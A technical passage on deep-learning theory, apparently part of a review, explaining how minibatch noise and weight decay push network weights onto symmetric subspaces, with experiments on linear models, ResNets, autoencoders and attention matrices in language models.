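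The gradient of the added term is ½ηHg, so over a time η it contributes −½η²Hg and cancels the unwanted term. For SGD, this holds for each minibatch loss separately. Averaging over minibatches gives the entropic term

S(θ) = (η/4)·E‖g_B‖²

where g_B is the minibatch gradient. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, call L + S the entropic loss. Where the full gradient is zero, S equals η/(4B) times the average squared gradient of a single example, so noise favours solutions at which single examples pull least on the weights.

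On the hyperbola uw = 1, each example's squared gradient is (y − x)²x²(u² + w²), and the entropic term is

S = (ησ²/(4B))(u² + 1/u²)

It is lowest at u² = w² = 1, which agrees with the shrinking imbalance. Here S has the same form as a weight-decay penalty of strength ησ²/(2B), the value found above.

Near a mirror with a single perpendicular direction, S also reproduces the condition for collapse. The loss on one minibatch changes by ½ξd² with the distance d, its squared gradient across the mirror is ξ²d², and L + S rises away from the mirror when

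E[ξ] + ½ηE[ξ²] > 0

which is the small-step threshold that follows from the Lyapunov exponent. With several perpendicular directions, the two calculations disagree. S is never negative and is zero wherever all example gradients vanish, so it counts all of the noise as a pull toward such points, even the sideways noise that pushes the weights away. For the linear unit with k inputs and pure noise as targets, S predicts attraction to zero weights for every k, whereas the direct calculation gives repulsion near zero for four or more inputs.

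Ziyin and colleagues prove that S breaks every continuous symmetry except those that preserve the length of the weight vector. Rescaling changes the lengths of gradients, so S varies along its orbits. Rotations preserve lengths, and S is constant along theirs. Reflections preserve lengths too, so L + S has the same mirrors as L. For Adam, with its separate step size for each weight, even the rotation symmetry generally fails. The theorem on layers of a ReLU network resembles the formula for one unit. At any minimum of the entropic loss with decay, two layers i and j satisfy

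η(E‖gᵢ‖² − E‖gⱼ‖²) = 2γ(‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²)

where gᵢ is the minibatch gradient for the layer with weights Wᵢ. Without weight decay, all layers have equally large gradients, and for very small steps all have equally large weights.

The name "entropic" refers to irreversibility. A step forward followed by a step backward, using the gradient at the new point, misses the starting point by about η²Hg, which equals 2η∇S. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows that this and three other measures of irreversibility lead to the same term for small steps.

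The evidence from nonlinear networks is indirect. When the learning rate of a ResNet-18 dropped during training on CIFAR-10, the gradients grew, as expected if the large learning rate had been suppressing them. Ziyin and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with Adam to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, with 5% of the target symbols replaced at random. After 1,000 steps, they raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The higher rate made the updates fluctuate less, whereas in a linear model it made them fluctuate more. Both results support a preference for small gradients, but neither shows whether the weights moved along an orbit or changed the network's function.

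### Learning the identity

*Learning the identity* tests the entropic term where the whole set of solutions is known. The network is a linear one with two residual layers,

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x

and the target is the input plus independent noise, y = x + ε. The inputs have d independent components of variance 1. Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the task, but so does any pair for which (I + W₂)(I + W₁) = I. The second layer can undo whatever invertible map the first applies. Every step uses fresh examples, and the loss is ‖y − f(x)‖², without the factor ½.

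With d = 1, η = 0.01 and B = 1, four runs first reached the hyperbola of solutions and then drifted along it. Each ended with both factors 1 + w₁ and 1 + w₂ near 1 or both near −1, where the entropic term is lowest.

In higher dimensions, suppose that the noise has variance λᵢ in output direction i. Let the first layer stretch that direction by aᵢ, so the second shrinks it by the same factor. The first layer's gradient contains the output noise, which passes back through the second layer and shrinks to a variance of λᵢ/aᵢ². The second layer's gradient contains its own input, whose variance is aᵢ². Adding the two contributions gives

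S = (ηd/B) Σ (aᵢ² + λᵢ/aᵢ²)

Each term is lowest at aᵢ = λᵢ^(1/4). The first layer's singular values should therefore be the fourth roots of the noise variances, and the second layer's should be the inverses of those roots. The rotation between the layers remains arbitrary because rotations do not change S.

When all variances equal 1, the predicted I + W₁ is orthogonal. In all 16 runs with d = 16, η = 0.02 and B = 64, I + W₁ was close to orthogonal after two million steps. Adding a weight decay of 0.02 (0.01 in the study's convention) also brought I + W₁ close to the identity. In some runs from larger initial weights, it instead approached a reflection, with one eigenvalue at −1 and the rest at 1, because no path of solutions connects reflections to the identity.

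With unequal noise variances, five runs with d = 16, η = 0.005 and B = 16 closely followed the fourth-root law. Here weight decay does not restore the zero solution. It adds the penalty

(γ/2) Σ ((aᵢ − 1)² + (1/aᵢ − 1)²)

whose slope vanishes at aᵢ = 1, whereas the slope of S does not vanish there unless λᵢ = 1. The compromise lies strictly between λᵢ^(1/4) and 1 for every finite γ. For λᵢ = 4 and these settings, the predicted singular value is 1.41 without decay, 1.31 with γ = 0.01 and 1.11 with γ = 0.1. Decay acts here as it does in ridge regression. Five runs at each strength of decay matched the predicted values closely.

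In six runs of three-layer networks with d = 16, η = 0.02 and B = 64, only the first and last layers depended on the unequal noise. The middle layer was a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, as the theory predicts. Six runs each with four and five layers, at d = 8 and the same step and batch sizes, gave the same pattern.

The agreement broke down when the inputs also had unequal variances and the directions of largest input variance and largest noise were 45 degrees apart. In two dimensions, with B = 8 and eight runs per setting, the learned matrices deviated more from the prediction than when the directions were parallel or perpendicular. The gap persisted as η fell from 0.02 to 0.005, so the neglected higher-order terms in η are probably not the cause. The study does not explain the gap, and it identifies when SGD minimises the entropic loss as its most basic open problem. Its claims are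 limited to small solvable models trained on fresh examples at a constant learning rate, without momentum or Adam.

The formula for S also implies that noise can favour sharper solutions. For these networks, the trace of the Hessian is proportional to Σ(aᵢ² + 1/aᵢ²), which is lowest when every aᵢ is 1. With equal noise variances, S is proportional to this trace, so noise selects the flattest solution. When λᵢ = 4, it selects aᵢ² = 2, where the term for direction i is 2.5, above its minimum of 2. According to the summary in *Learning the identity*, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in their own solvable model, and Aladrah and colleagues (2026) explain geometrically how changing the parametrisation can control what noise selects.

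### Noise without a balance point

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. If the hidden layer has fewer units than the input, the network must discard some information. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that noise drives the layers in such a network away from balance.

The smallest case has two inputs, x₁ with the larger variance λ₁ and x₂ with variance λ₂, and one hidden unit. At the best solution, the encoder computes ux₁ and the decoder multiplies it by w, with uw = 1, so the output is (x₁, 0) and the error is (0, −x₂). The encoder's gradient is proportional to w times the error in the first output, so it is zero on every example. The decoder's weight to the second output still has the gradient −ux₁x₂. Noise therefore acts only on the decoder, and the decoder's squared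 length minus the encoder's grows on average by η²u²c/B per step, where c is the average of x₁²x₂². The entropic term S is proportional to u² = 1/w², so it approaches its minimum as w goes to infinity.

The growth slows as u shrinks. For small steps, s = w² follows

ds/dτ · (1 + 1/s²) = c/s, with τ = η²/B times the number of steps

so s eventually grows like the square root of time. Meanwhile the curvature across the valley, λ₁(s + 1/s), rises. Growth ends when this curvature reaches about 2/η, beyond which gradient descent overshoots and becomes unstable. Simulations by Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth with several hidden units agree with both the growth law and this limit. With λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.5 and independent Gaussian inputs, c is 0.5. A balanced start with η = 0.01 and B = 1 then leads to s = 10 after about a million steps, but reaches the limit of 200 only after about 400 million. With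 η = 0.1, the equation puts the limit at 20 and the time at about 40,000 steps.

This growth raises the largest Hessian eigenvalue even though the function has stopped changing. A rise in sharpness during training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network is still learning. Other measures of sharpness can fall as the decoder grows, and one based on minibatches does.

The result is consistent with the theorem on balance points, which allows them to lie at infinity. It depends on noiseless targets, because independent noise on the first output would give the encoder a gradient again and create a finite balance point. Weight decay also limits the growth. Equating decay and noise gives s² = 1 + ηc/(2γB), so γ = 0.0001 holds s at about 5 in the example with η = 0.01. The analysis covers linear networks, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth report only preliminary evidence of the same drift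 in ReLU autoencoders.

### The same function with factored weights

None of the drifts so far removes a unit or lowers a rank. In the identity task, the mirrors of the product (I + W₂)(I + W₁) lie where both factors are singular, so no point on them solves the task. Replacing each weight matrix by a product, Wₗ = AₗBₗ, creates another mirror. Reversing the signs of Aₗ and Bₗ together leaves the network unchanged, and the symmetric subspace is Aₗ = Bₗ = 0, where the residual layer returns its input unchanged. If Aₗ and Bₗ are square, the network can represent exactly the same functions as before.

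The gradient for Aₗ contains Bₗ and the gradient for Bₗ contains Aₗ, so when all factors are zero, every example has zero gradient and S is zero. *Learning the identity* proves that no other solution of the task has this property. The mechanism resembles an L1 penalty. In one dimension, S contains a² + b² for each residual weight ab, which is at least 2|ab|. This lower bound rises linearly with the size of the residual weight, and no term in S favors a nonzero value.

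The study compared the two parametrisations without weight decay, using d = 16, η = 0.02, B = 64, 800,000 steps and six runs per setting. The linear networks started with identical nonzero residual maps. In the ReLU networks, each residual layer added either Wₗ·ReLU(h) or Aₗ·ReLU(Bₗh) to its input h, so the networks computed different functions even though they started from the same matrices. The table gives the typical size of what the residual layers add, relative to the size of the input and summed over both layers.

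| Weights | Activation | Equal noise | Unequal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | linear | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| direct | ReLU | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| factored | linear | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| factored | ReLU | 0.0028 | 0.0030 |

All the networks learned the identity to within 1% of the input size, so the learned function cannot explain the difference in collapse. Collapse depends on how the weights enter the function, so a claim such as "noise drives residual layers to zero" is incomplete unless it specifies the parametrisation.

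The experiment does not show that the factors reach exactly zero. Close to zero, in a factored layer with 16 inputs and outputs, the sideways noise outweighs the inward pull, so a hidden unit with very small weights tends to grow until the loss limits its growth. The factors should then hover around a small nonzero size, which is consistent with the values in the table. In that case the zero solution would not be an attractive set in the strict sense, even though every factored run ended near it.

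## Sparsity, low rank and redundant units in trained networks

Trained networks often contain weights near zero, weight matrices of low rank, and hidden units that have vanished or that duplicate other units. Collapse onto symmetric subspaces could explain all three, but the final weights are not enough to tell whether noise or weight decay caused the collapse. In the linear teacher-student model of Chen and colleagues, a mode with signal s̃ that survives the noise has an average singular value of s̃ − ηζ²/2. Without noise, weight decay of strength ηζ²/2 would shrink it to the same value. To separate the two causes, an experiment has to change one while holding the other fixed, and it can remove the symmetry as a further control.

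### Sparse weights

Ziyin ran the same linear regression in two forms, each predicting one number from 200 normally distributed inputs. The plain form has one weight per input. The other form replaces each weight with a product uᵢwᵢ, which adds a mirror symmetry for every input and leaves the set of possible predictions unchanged. Ziyin trained both with SGD for 100,000 steps on fresh examples, using a batch size of 1 and no momentum or weight decay. The plain form did not become sparse at any learning rate, while the product form became sparser as the learning rate rose.

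The target was the average of the 200 inputs plus random noise, so the best weights are all 1/200 and a sparse solution is wrong. But each wrong zero raises the loss very little. If the inputs and the noise have variance 1, the loss is about 0.5 at the optimum and only 0.25% higher when half of the weights are zero. With a signal of 0.005 per weight, the small-step condition for collapse gives a threshold near η = 0.01. Each mirror involves only one pair of numbers, so no sideways noise pushes the weights away. The experiment shows that noise alone can produce zeros, but under the conditions most favourable to the theory.

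Small starting weights can also produce sparse solutions in this kind of model. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Woodworth and others that gradient flow from small weights acts like an L1 penalty, and later work in which large steps and minibatch noise strengthened the effect. This effect selects among the many solutions that fit a limited training set. It probably doesn't explain the zeros in Ziyin's runs, because those runs used fresh examples, for which only one set of weights is optimal.

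In a second comparison, Ziyin trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a version in which every weight was a product of two numbers, both with weight decay of 0.0005 for 200 epochs (passes through the data). Both reached about 93% test accuracy. Many weights in the product version ended below 10⁻⁶ in size, and setting them to zero made no discernible difference. The product version took about as long to train and used less than 10% more memory at a batch size of 128.

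In an ordinary network, the sign-flip mirror symmetries act on whole units, not individual weights, so the mechanism predicts that whole units or convolutional channels disappear. It does not explain the small weights scattered through otherwise active units, which are many of the weights that pruning methods remove.

### Low-rank matrices

Ziyin tested the rotation symmetry with a product of two 200 × 200 matrices, f(x) = WUx. The target was y = μx + (1 − μ)ε, where the variance of the noise ε fell from 2 in the first output to 0.01 in the last. SGD again used one fresh example per step and no weight decay. Raising the learning rate or the share of noise lowered the rank of the solution. The best product is μ times the identity, which has full rank, so noise had again caused SGD to lose directions it should have kept.

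The control, a residual version (I + W)(I + U)x, kept its full rank. Adding the identity only moves the mirrors, so this control tests the effect of the starting point more than that of the symmetry, because its singular values start near 1, far from any mirror. A sharper test would check which directions disappear. All 200 have the same signal μ, so the theory predicts that the outputs with the most noise disappear first, but the total rank does not show whether they did.

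Weight decay without noise gives a similar result. Ziyin trained a product of two 50 × 50 matrices on 200 examples with full-batch gradient descent, and the rank fell steadily as the weight decay rose.

For deep networks, there is an argument for low rank that makes no use of symmetry. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, write the weight matrix of a layer as the result of its last n updates:

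W_T = (1 − ηγ)ⁿ W_{T−n} − η Σ (1 − ηγ)^{j−1} G_{T−j}, with j running from 1 to n

Here G is the minibatch gradient. In a fully connected layer, the gradient of one example is a matrix of rank one, because it is the product of a column of error signals and a row of inputs. The sum therefore has rank at most nB. Weight decay makes the first term fade, so after enough steps the matrix is close to one built from the nB most recent example gradients. If the size of the weights settles down, the matrix is within a relative distance ε of one with rank at most

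B · ln(2/ε) / (ηγ)

For convolutional layers, the bound is larger by a factor equal to the number of image patches that the layer processes.

The bound holds for any data and any starting point, but it is rarely small enough to matter. Galanti and colleagues show that it can limit the rank in a network of width 10,000, trained with B = 6, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.016 in the convention used here. With a tolerance of ε = 0.3, the bound is about 7,100. With the more usual B = 128, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.0005, and ε = 0.1, it is 7.7 million, far above the size of any layer. The bound goes to infinity as γ goes to zero, which is why Galanti and colleagues expect weight decay to be necessary for low rank. But an infinite upper bound does not prove that the rank stays high, so the evidence that weight decay is necessary has to come from their experiments.

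In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay each lowered the average rank across layers. Rank here means the number of singular values above a thousandth of the matrix norm. Without weight decay, batch size had almost no effect on rank. Fully connected networks and a small vision transformer showed the same pattern. Smaller batches also lowered the rank in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and the trend with learning rate appeared on three other image datasets.

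Two details weaken the case that smaller batches reduce rank. First, the singular values formed a group of large ones and a group of small ones, and the number in each group was about the same for every batch size. Smaller batches made the large values larger and the small ones smaller, so more of the small ones fell below the cut-off and the measured rank dropped without any sudden loss of dimensions. Second, Galanti and colleagues fixed the number of epochs, so halving the batch size doubled the number of steps and with it the total amount of weight decay.

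Galanti and colleagues conclude that low rank has a marginal effect on generalization and is not essential to it. Among networks that fitted the training data perfectly, those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and somewhat better test accuracy, but batch size affects many things besides rank.

### Vanished and duplicate units

The exchange symmetry predicts that some units in a layer become copies of each other. Ziyin looked for this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128, computing the correlations between the activations of the 128 units in the last hidden layer on 2,000 test images. With a weight decay of 0.001, the units formed blocks with strongly correlated activations, but such blocks were very rare without weight decay. The pattern was similar before and after the activation function.

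Correlated activations are weaker evidence of a symmetric subspace than equal weights are. Two ReLU units whose incoming weights have the same direction but different lengths have perfectly correlated activations, and weight decay alone can align their directions without making the units equal. Blocks of correlated units in the last layer of a classifier also have a simpler explanation. Late in training with weight decay, all images of a class produce nearly the same activations. With ten classes, each of 128 units then takes only about ten distinct values, one per class, so many units can correlate without having equal weights.

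Chen and colleagues compared the weights themselves. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They replaced ReLU with GELU in both networks and left normalisation and dropout out of VGG-16. For two units with weight vectors wᵢ and wⱼ, they measured

2‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² / (‖wᵢ‖² + ‖wⱼ‖²)

This distance is 0 for identical units and close to 2 for unrelated ones, since random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In some layers, the distances between pairs gathered around 2 early in training and stayed there, while in others a second peak grew near 0. When Chen and colleagues sorted the units by their incoming weights alone, the distances between outgoing weights showed the same clusters. Two units lie on the exchange mirror only if both their incoming and outgoing weights match, so this is better evidence of a symmetric subspace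 than correlated activations are.

They counted a unit as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were both below 10% of the largest norm in the layer. They counted two of the remaining units as identical if the difference between their weights was less than 10% of their norm, which for vectors of equal length means an angle of less than 6 degrees. Their appendix gives a looser cut-off of 0.1 in the distance above, which allows an angle of up to 18 degrees. Both cut-offs are strict for vectors with hundreds of components, but meeting them does not show that the units lie exactly on the mirror. The result is the fraction of independent units in each layer, which does not separate units that vanished from units that merged.

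After 100,000 steps, both networks usually had fewer independent units when trained with higher learning rates. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent units dropped sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. Chen and colleagues interpret this as collapse removing excess capacity.

However, a higher learning rate also increases the effect of weight decay. All of these runs used γ = 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, so a weight that received no gradient shrank by a factor of about 1 − 0.005η per step. Over 100,000 steps, such a weight keeps 61% of its size at η = 0.001, 0.7% at η = 0.01, and almost none at η = 0.1. Units that do not help reduce the loss would vanish faster at higher learning rates even if the gradients had no noise. Decay also erases the random initial differences between two units that learn the same thing.

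Another experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids this problem. They gave a random fraction of the examples in each minibatch a wrong label and kept the learning rate fixed, at 0.01 for VGG-16 and 0.02 for ResNet-18, for a million steps. More label noise left fewer independent units. Weight decay was the same in all runs, so this is their best evidence that noise plays a role. The experiment does not isolate noise completely, because wrong labels also make the average loss push weights away from a mirror less strongly, and the same weight decay can then hold them at the mirror.

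Chen and colleagues found no simple relationship between batch size and the number of independent units, although in theory a smaller batch should act like a higher learning rate. They fixed the learning rate at 0.02 and averaged four runs for each batch size. They suggest that the cause of the irregular results is shuffled sampling, in which each example appears once per pass, together with the random changes made to the training images. Their runs had the same number of steps, and so the same total weight decay, at every batch size. Galanti and colleagues let the number of steps grow as the batch shrank, and found a clear trend in rank. This suggests that much of the trend came from the additional decay, but the comparison is indirect because one study counted units and the other singular values.

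### The timing of the learning-rate drop

Image classifiers often improve when they train for a long time at a high learning rate before the rate is lowered, even if the loss stopped falling long before then. Chen and colleagues attribute this to collapse toward symmetric subspaces, which continues after the loss levels off and brings unneeded units very close to those subspaces by the time the rate drops.

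They tested this by training VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.1, then dropping the rate to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps and averaging eight runs for each case. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but later drops still gave higher final test accuracy. Networks that spent longer at the high rate also had fewer independent units when the rate dropped.

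The two results are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it. Weight decay alone would shrink a weight with no gradient to 0.7% of its size after 10,000 steps at this rate and to about two billionths after 40,000, so units could be lost without noise. It is also unclear whether having fewer units caused the better accuracy. This could be tested by removing the same units at the early drop and checking whether accuracy improves, or by preventing collapse throughout the long phase and checking whether the benefit disappears.

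The causal link between shrinkage and lower test loss is clear only in the linear simulation by Chen and colleagues. A teacher of rank 8 generated 1,024 noisy examples with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. The student trained for 50,000 steps at a high learning rate, then for 10,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. Students trained with more label noise had lower test loss. When Chen and colleagues replaced the label noise with ordinary minibatch noise, students trained with smaller batches did better. By design, label noise in this model shrinks the student's modes without changing their directions, so its benefit must come from the shrinkage.

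### Why noise alone may fail in deep networks

The results without weight decay appear to conflict. In Ziyin's regression and matrix factorisation, noise alone produced zeros and low rank. In the networks of Galanti and colleagues, changing the noise had almost no effect on the rank unless weight decay was present. Similarly, Ziyin's ResNet-18 showed hardly any blocks of correlated units without weight decay, even at a high learning rate. Chen and colleagues did not test deep networks without weight decay.

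There are at least three ways to reconcile these results. The first is that the noise may last longer in some settings than in others. In the linear tests, the targets contain errors that no model can predict, so single examples keep producing gradients throughout training. A classifier trained without weight decay can fit every training image and grow increasingly confident, which shrinks the gradients of single examples towards zero. Weight decay limits the weights and keeps the loss above zero, which sustains the noise, so its contribution to collapse may be partly indirect.

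Normalisation layers have a similar effect. Without weight decay, the norm of the weights before them grows with every step, so a fixed learning rate changes their direction less and less. With weight decay, the norm settles at a finite value and the changes in direction remain large.

The number of directions across a mirror also differs. A unit with hundreds of inputs receives much more sideways noise than a product of two numbers does, and the calculation for a linear unit showed that this noise can push the unit away from zero. Weight decay would then have to pull it back. These explanations are compatible, but an experiment could separate them by counting vanished and duplicate units in deep networks of several widths, trained without weight decay and with label noise that never disappears.

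### Learning that starts from small weights

Low rank can also arise because a network has not yet learned the remaining directions. If the initial weights are small, a linear network learns its modes one at a time, and between two modes it stays near a saddle. In a balanced two-layer network under gradient flow, a mode with signal s and initial singular value a₀ reaches half its final size after a time of about

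ln(s/a₀) / (2s)

With a₀ = 10⁻⁶, modes with signals 1, 0.1 and 0.01 take about 7, 58 and 460 units of time to learn. A network trained without gradient noise or weight decay and stopped at time 100 has learned only the first two modes, so its rank is effectively two.

Kobayashi and colleagues note that by 2022 several groups had shown that small initial weights lead deep linear networks to low rank. Later work extended the idea to nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) finds a low-rank bias in the first escape from a saddle. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) use the same saddle-to-saddle dynamics to explain a bias toward simple solutions across several architectures.

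Staged learning and collapse both involve symmetric subspaces. While a mode or a unit is still unlearned, the network is close to a symmetric subspace and learns slowly because gradients perpendicular to the subspace are small there. Staged learning moves the network away from the subspace, so the rank rises during training, whereas collapse starts farther away and moves the network towards it, so the rank falls.

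Experiments by Chen and colleagues favour collapse over staged learning from small weights. Pairs of units that started out unrelated became duplicates during training, and the number of independent units kept falling after the loss had levelled off. Staged learning predicts neither result. Both accounts are consistent with a low rank at the end of training, so measurements at several points in training are much more informative.

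### Flat minima and dead units

Label noise can favour sparse solutions even without a saddle. Chen and colleagues cite proofs by Blanc, Damian and others that gradient descent with label noise, once near a set of minima, moves along it as if the trace of the Hessian were a penalty. The trace is the sum of the curvatures, so training drifts toward flatter minima. In the two-weight model the trace is u² + w², which is at least 2|uw|. Penalizing the trace therefore acts like an L1 penalty on the slope uw, as weight decay does. Vivien and others proved a related link to the lasso for models that are quadratic in their weights.

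The two explanations differ in what happens to the training loss. Drift along a set of minima leaves the loss unchanged, while collapse onto a saddle keeps it higher than it could be, because the network fails to learn part of the signal. In Ziyin's regression, the zeros raised the loss, so drift along minima cannot account for them. For the networks that Chen and colleagues trained with wrong labels, we cannot tell from the number of independent units which explanation is right. To test this, one could move the collapsed units slightly off their mirrors and continue training with full-batch gradient descent and no weight decay. The loss would soon fall if the network had been at a saddle, but would hardly change if it had been at a flat minimum.

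Some units may vanish simply because they are ReLU units that have died. A large step can kill a unit, and weight decay then shrinks its weights until it counts as vanished. Without weight decay, a dead unit keeps large weights, and the rank of the weight matrices does not fall. Dead units could therefore explain why Galanti and colleagues found that learning rate and batch size affect the rank only when weight decay is on. But most of their networks normalise each unit's input over the minibatch, which makes a unit less likely to be silent on every example. Chen and colleagues also found vanished units in networks with GELU, whose slope is tiny but not exactly zero for very negative inputs. In networks with ReLU and no normalisation, a count of vanished units should come with a record of which ones died before their weights shrank.

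### Attention matrices in transformers

Transformers have the rotation symmetry because each attention head multiplies its query and key matrices, and also its value and output matrices. Ziyin trained tiny transformers with one or two attention layers to infer a linear rule from 49 examples in the input. Training used Adam on the full batch, so there was no minibatch noise. Stronger weight decay lowered the ranks of the query and key matrices. The two ranks rose and fell together within a layer but not between layers, which is consistent with a symmetric subspace where both matrices lose the same direction.

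Kobayashi and colleagues found lower ranks with stronger weight decay in larger models, including a language model with 125 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of text. The effect on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better), was small. With a weight decay of 0.25 on the other layers, perplexity was 11.63 without weight decay on the attention layers, 11.52 with 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25.

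In Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, the rows of each head's query matrix have nearly the same lengths as the corresponding rows of its key matrix. Weight decay would produce this balance between the two factors, but the observation is only weak evidence that weight decay lowered the rank, because two wide random matrices with the same variance are nearly balanced from the start and plain gradient flow preserves the balance.

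Newer and larger experiments show a weaker effect. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, varying only the weight decay in AdamW. In the OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters, more weight decay again lowered the rank of the attention matrices, but at the common setting of 0.1 they still had almost full rank. A setting of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product and left the value-output product close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-output product fell suddenly at settings above 1.0, and performance dropped markedly at the same point.

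One reason the default weight decay has a weak effect is that it shrinks weights slowly. With a typical learning rate of 0.0003 and γ = 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient takes about 33,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its size, compared with 3,300 steps at γ = 1.0. This is consistent with the experiment by Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, in which ordinary weight decay left the larger language model hard to compress.

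The difference between the two products is harder to explain by symmetry, since both have the same rotation symmetry and the same weight decay. Either the signal strength or the way AdamW scales the steps must differ between them. The theory predicts when a direction should disappear given its signal, but nobody has measured these signals in the models that Han and colleagues trained. Their results support a pull towards unequal singular values that grows with weight decay, but give little evidence that default training of language models ends on a low-rank symmetric subspace.

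### Training that uses each example once

Most of the evidence for collapse in deep networks comes from image classifiers trained on the same images hundreds of times. Large language models usually train on most of their data only once. Vyas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that SGD noise is insignificant in this setting, which they call online learning. If they are right, the part of the mechanism that depends on noise may have little effect on the largest models.

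The argument cannot hold in general, because Ziyin's regression and matrix factorisation also used each example only once, and noise still changed their solutions completely. The outcome depends on how strong the noise is relative to the signal. For small steps, the learning rate needed for collapse grows in proportion to the batch size. In the regression with 200 inputs, it is about 0.01 for B = 1 and about 10 for B = 1,000. Language models train with large batches, which should make collapse through noise much harder. But their targets always contain unpredictable variation, because several words can follow the same text. The noise therefore remains even when the model has learned all it can, whereas it disappears for a classifier that fits every image.

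Detecting collapse in single-pass training requires inspecting the weights, because comparing losses can miss it. In the regression, half of the weights could vanish while the loss rose by only 0.25%. Two runs with different noise could reach almost the same loss but differ greatly in how many units or directions they use.

Weight decay can reduce rank without repeated examples. Kobayashi and colleagues trained their language model entirely online, and its attention matrices still lost rank as weight decay increased. For large transformers, weight decay is therefore a better supported cause than gradient noise, although at default strength it leaves most directions in place.

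## Collapsed representations and the test of removing the symmetry

When a weight matrix loses rank, the activations it produces, which are the network's representation of its input, also span fewer dimensions. Researchers use "collapse" for three ways a representation can shrink, and Ziyin attributes all three to symmetries of the loss. An experiment can test this claim by removing the symmetry from a network and checking whether the collapse still happens.

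### Three kinds of collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in classifiers in 2020. Late in training, the activations before the last layer become almost identical for all images of the same class, and the class averages form a regular simplex, the general form of an equilateral triangle or regular tetrahedron. Measured from their common centre, the averages have equal lengths, and every pair forms the same angle. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees and the averages span nine directions, however many units the layer has. The network still classifies well after this collapse.

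Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without labels. SimCLR, a common method, makes two randomly altered versions of each image and trains the network to produce similar output vectors for the two versions and dissimilar ones for different images. The outputs can end up in a small subspace, which leaves fewer directions for telling images apart. This is called dimensional collapse.

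Posterior collapse happens in variational autoencoders. The encoder turns an input into a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a random sample of that distribution. The loss is the reconstruction error plus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed distribution called the prior. A latent variable has collapsed if its distribution equals the prior for every input, so it carries no information about the input.

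Ziyin holds a different symmetry responsible in each case. In the autoencoder, it is a joint rotation of the encoder's last matrix and the decoder's first, which cancels in the reconstruction and leaves the usual prior unchanged. Many encoders learn a separate variance for each latent variable, and a general rotation then changes the loss. But reversing the sign of one latent variable in both matrices still leaves the loss unchanged, and this reflection is enough for the variable to be lost.

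In self-supervised learning, the loss depends only on inner products between output vectors, so rotating the last matrix W alone leaves it unchanged. For each direction n, the symmetric subspace is nᵀW = 0, where the outputs have no component along n, and no second matrix has to lose that direction too. For neural collapse, Ziyin points to the symmetry under exchanging hidden units and to blocks of correlated units in ResNet-18, but equal activations within each class would produce those blocks anyway.

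### Posterior collapse needs no weight decay

An autoencoder with one input x of variance v and one latent variable shows what drives posterior collapse. The encoder computes the mean wx and adds noise of variance s², and the decoder multiplies the result by u. With the squared loss ½(x − output)², the average loss near u = w = 0, where the best s² is 1, is approximately

a constant + ½u² − v·uw + ½βv·w²

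The point u = w = 0 is a minimum exactly when β > v. The latent variable therefore collapses if β exceeds the variance it could explain, even though the loss contains no weight decay. The KL term penalizes the encoder weight and the noise in the latent variable penalizes the decoder weight, and together these penalties have the same effect as weight decay in other models. With several latent variables, the same threshold applies to each principal direction of the data.

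### Where the simplex comes from

Mirror symmetry plus weight decay predicts that directions disappear. This describes most of what happens in dimensional and posterior collapse, but only part of neural collapse. Ten class averages that span nine directions could have any lengths and angles, and the images of one class could still spread out within those directions, without changing the rank.

A simpler model produces the whole pattern. It treats the activations before the last layer as free variables, with one vector hᵢ per training image, as if the earlier layers could produce any activations at all. With the last matrix W, image i has the class scores Whᵢ, and training minimises

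(1/N) Σ ℓ(Whᵢ, yᵢ) + (γ_W/2)‖W‖² + (γ_H/2) Σ ‖hᵢ‖²

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Suppose that there are K classes with n images each, so N = nK, and at least K − 1 units.

The first step is to show that within-class variation disappears. For a fixed W, each hᵢ solves its own minimisation problem, which depends on the image only through its class. The problem is strictly convex, so it has only one solution, and all images of a class therefore have the same activations.

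The shape of the class averages follows from the scores. W and the activations affect the loss only through their product, so the two penalties act like a nuclear-norm penalty on the matrix of scores, as in the low-rank case. As a function of the scores, the problem is convex and symmetric across classes, so averaging a solution over all relabellings of the classes cannot make it worse. Because the solution is unique, it must already be the same for every class. Each image then has one score for the right class and the same lower score for every wrong class. Adding a constant to all scores leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, and the penalty is smallest when each image's scores sum to zero. The inner products between class activations are proportional to these scores, so the class averages have equal lengths and equal angles between them.

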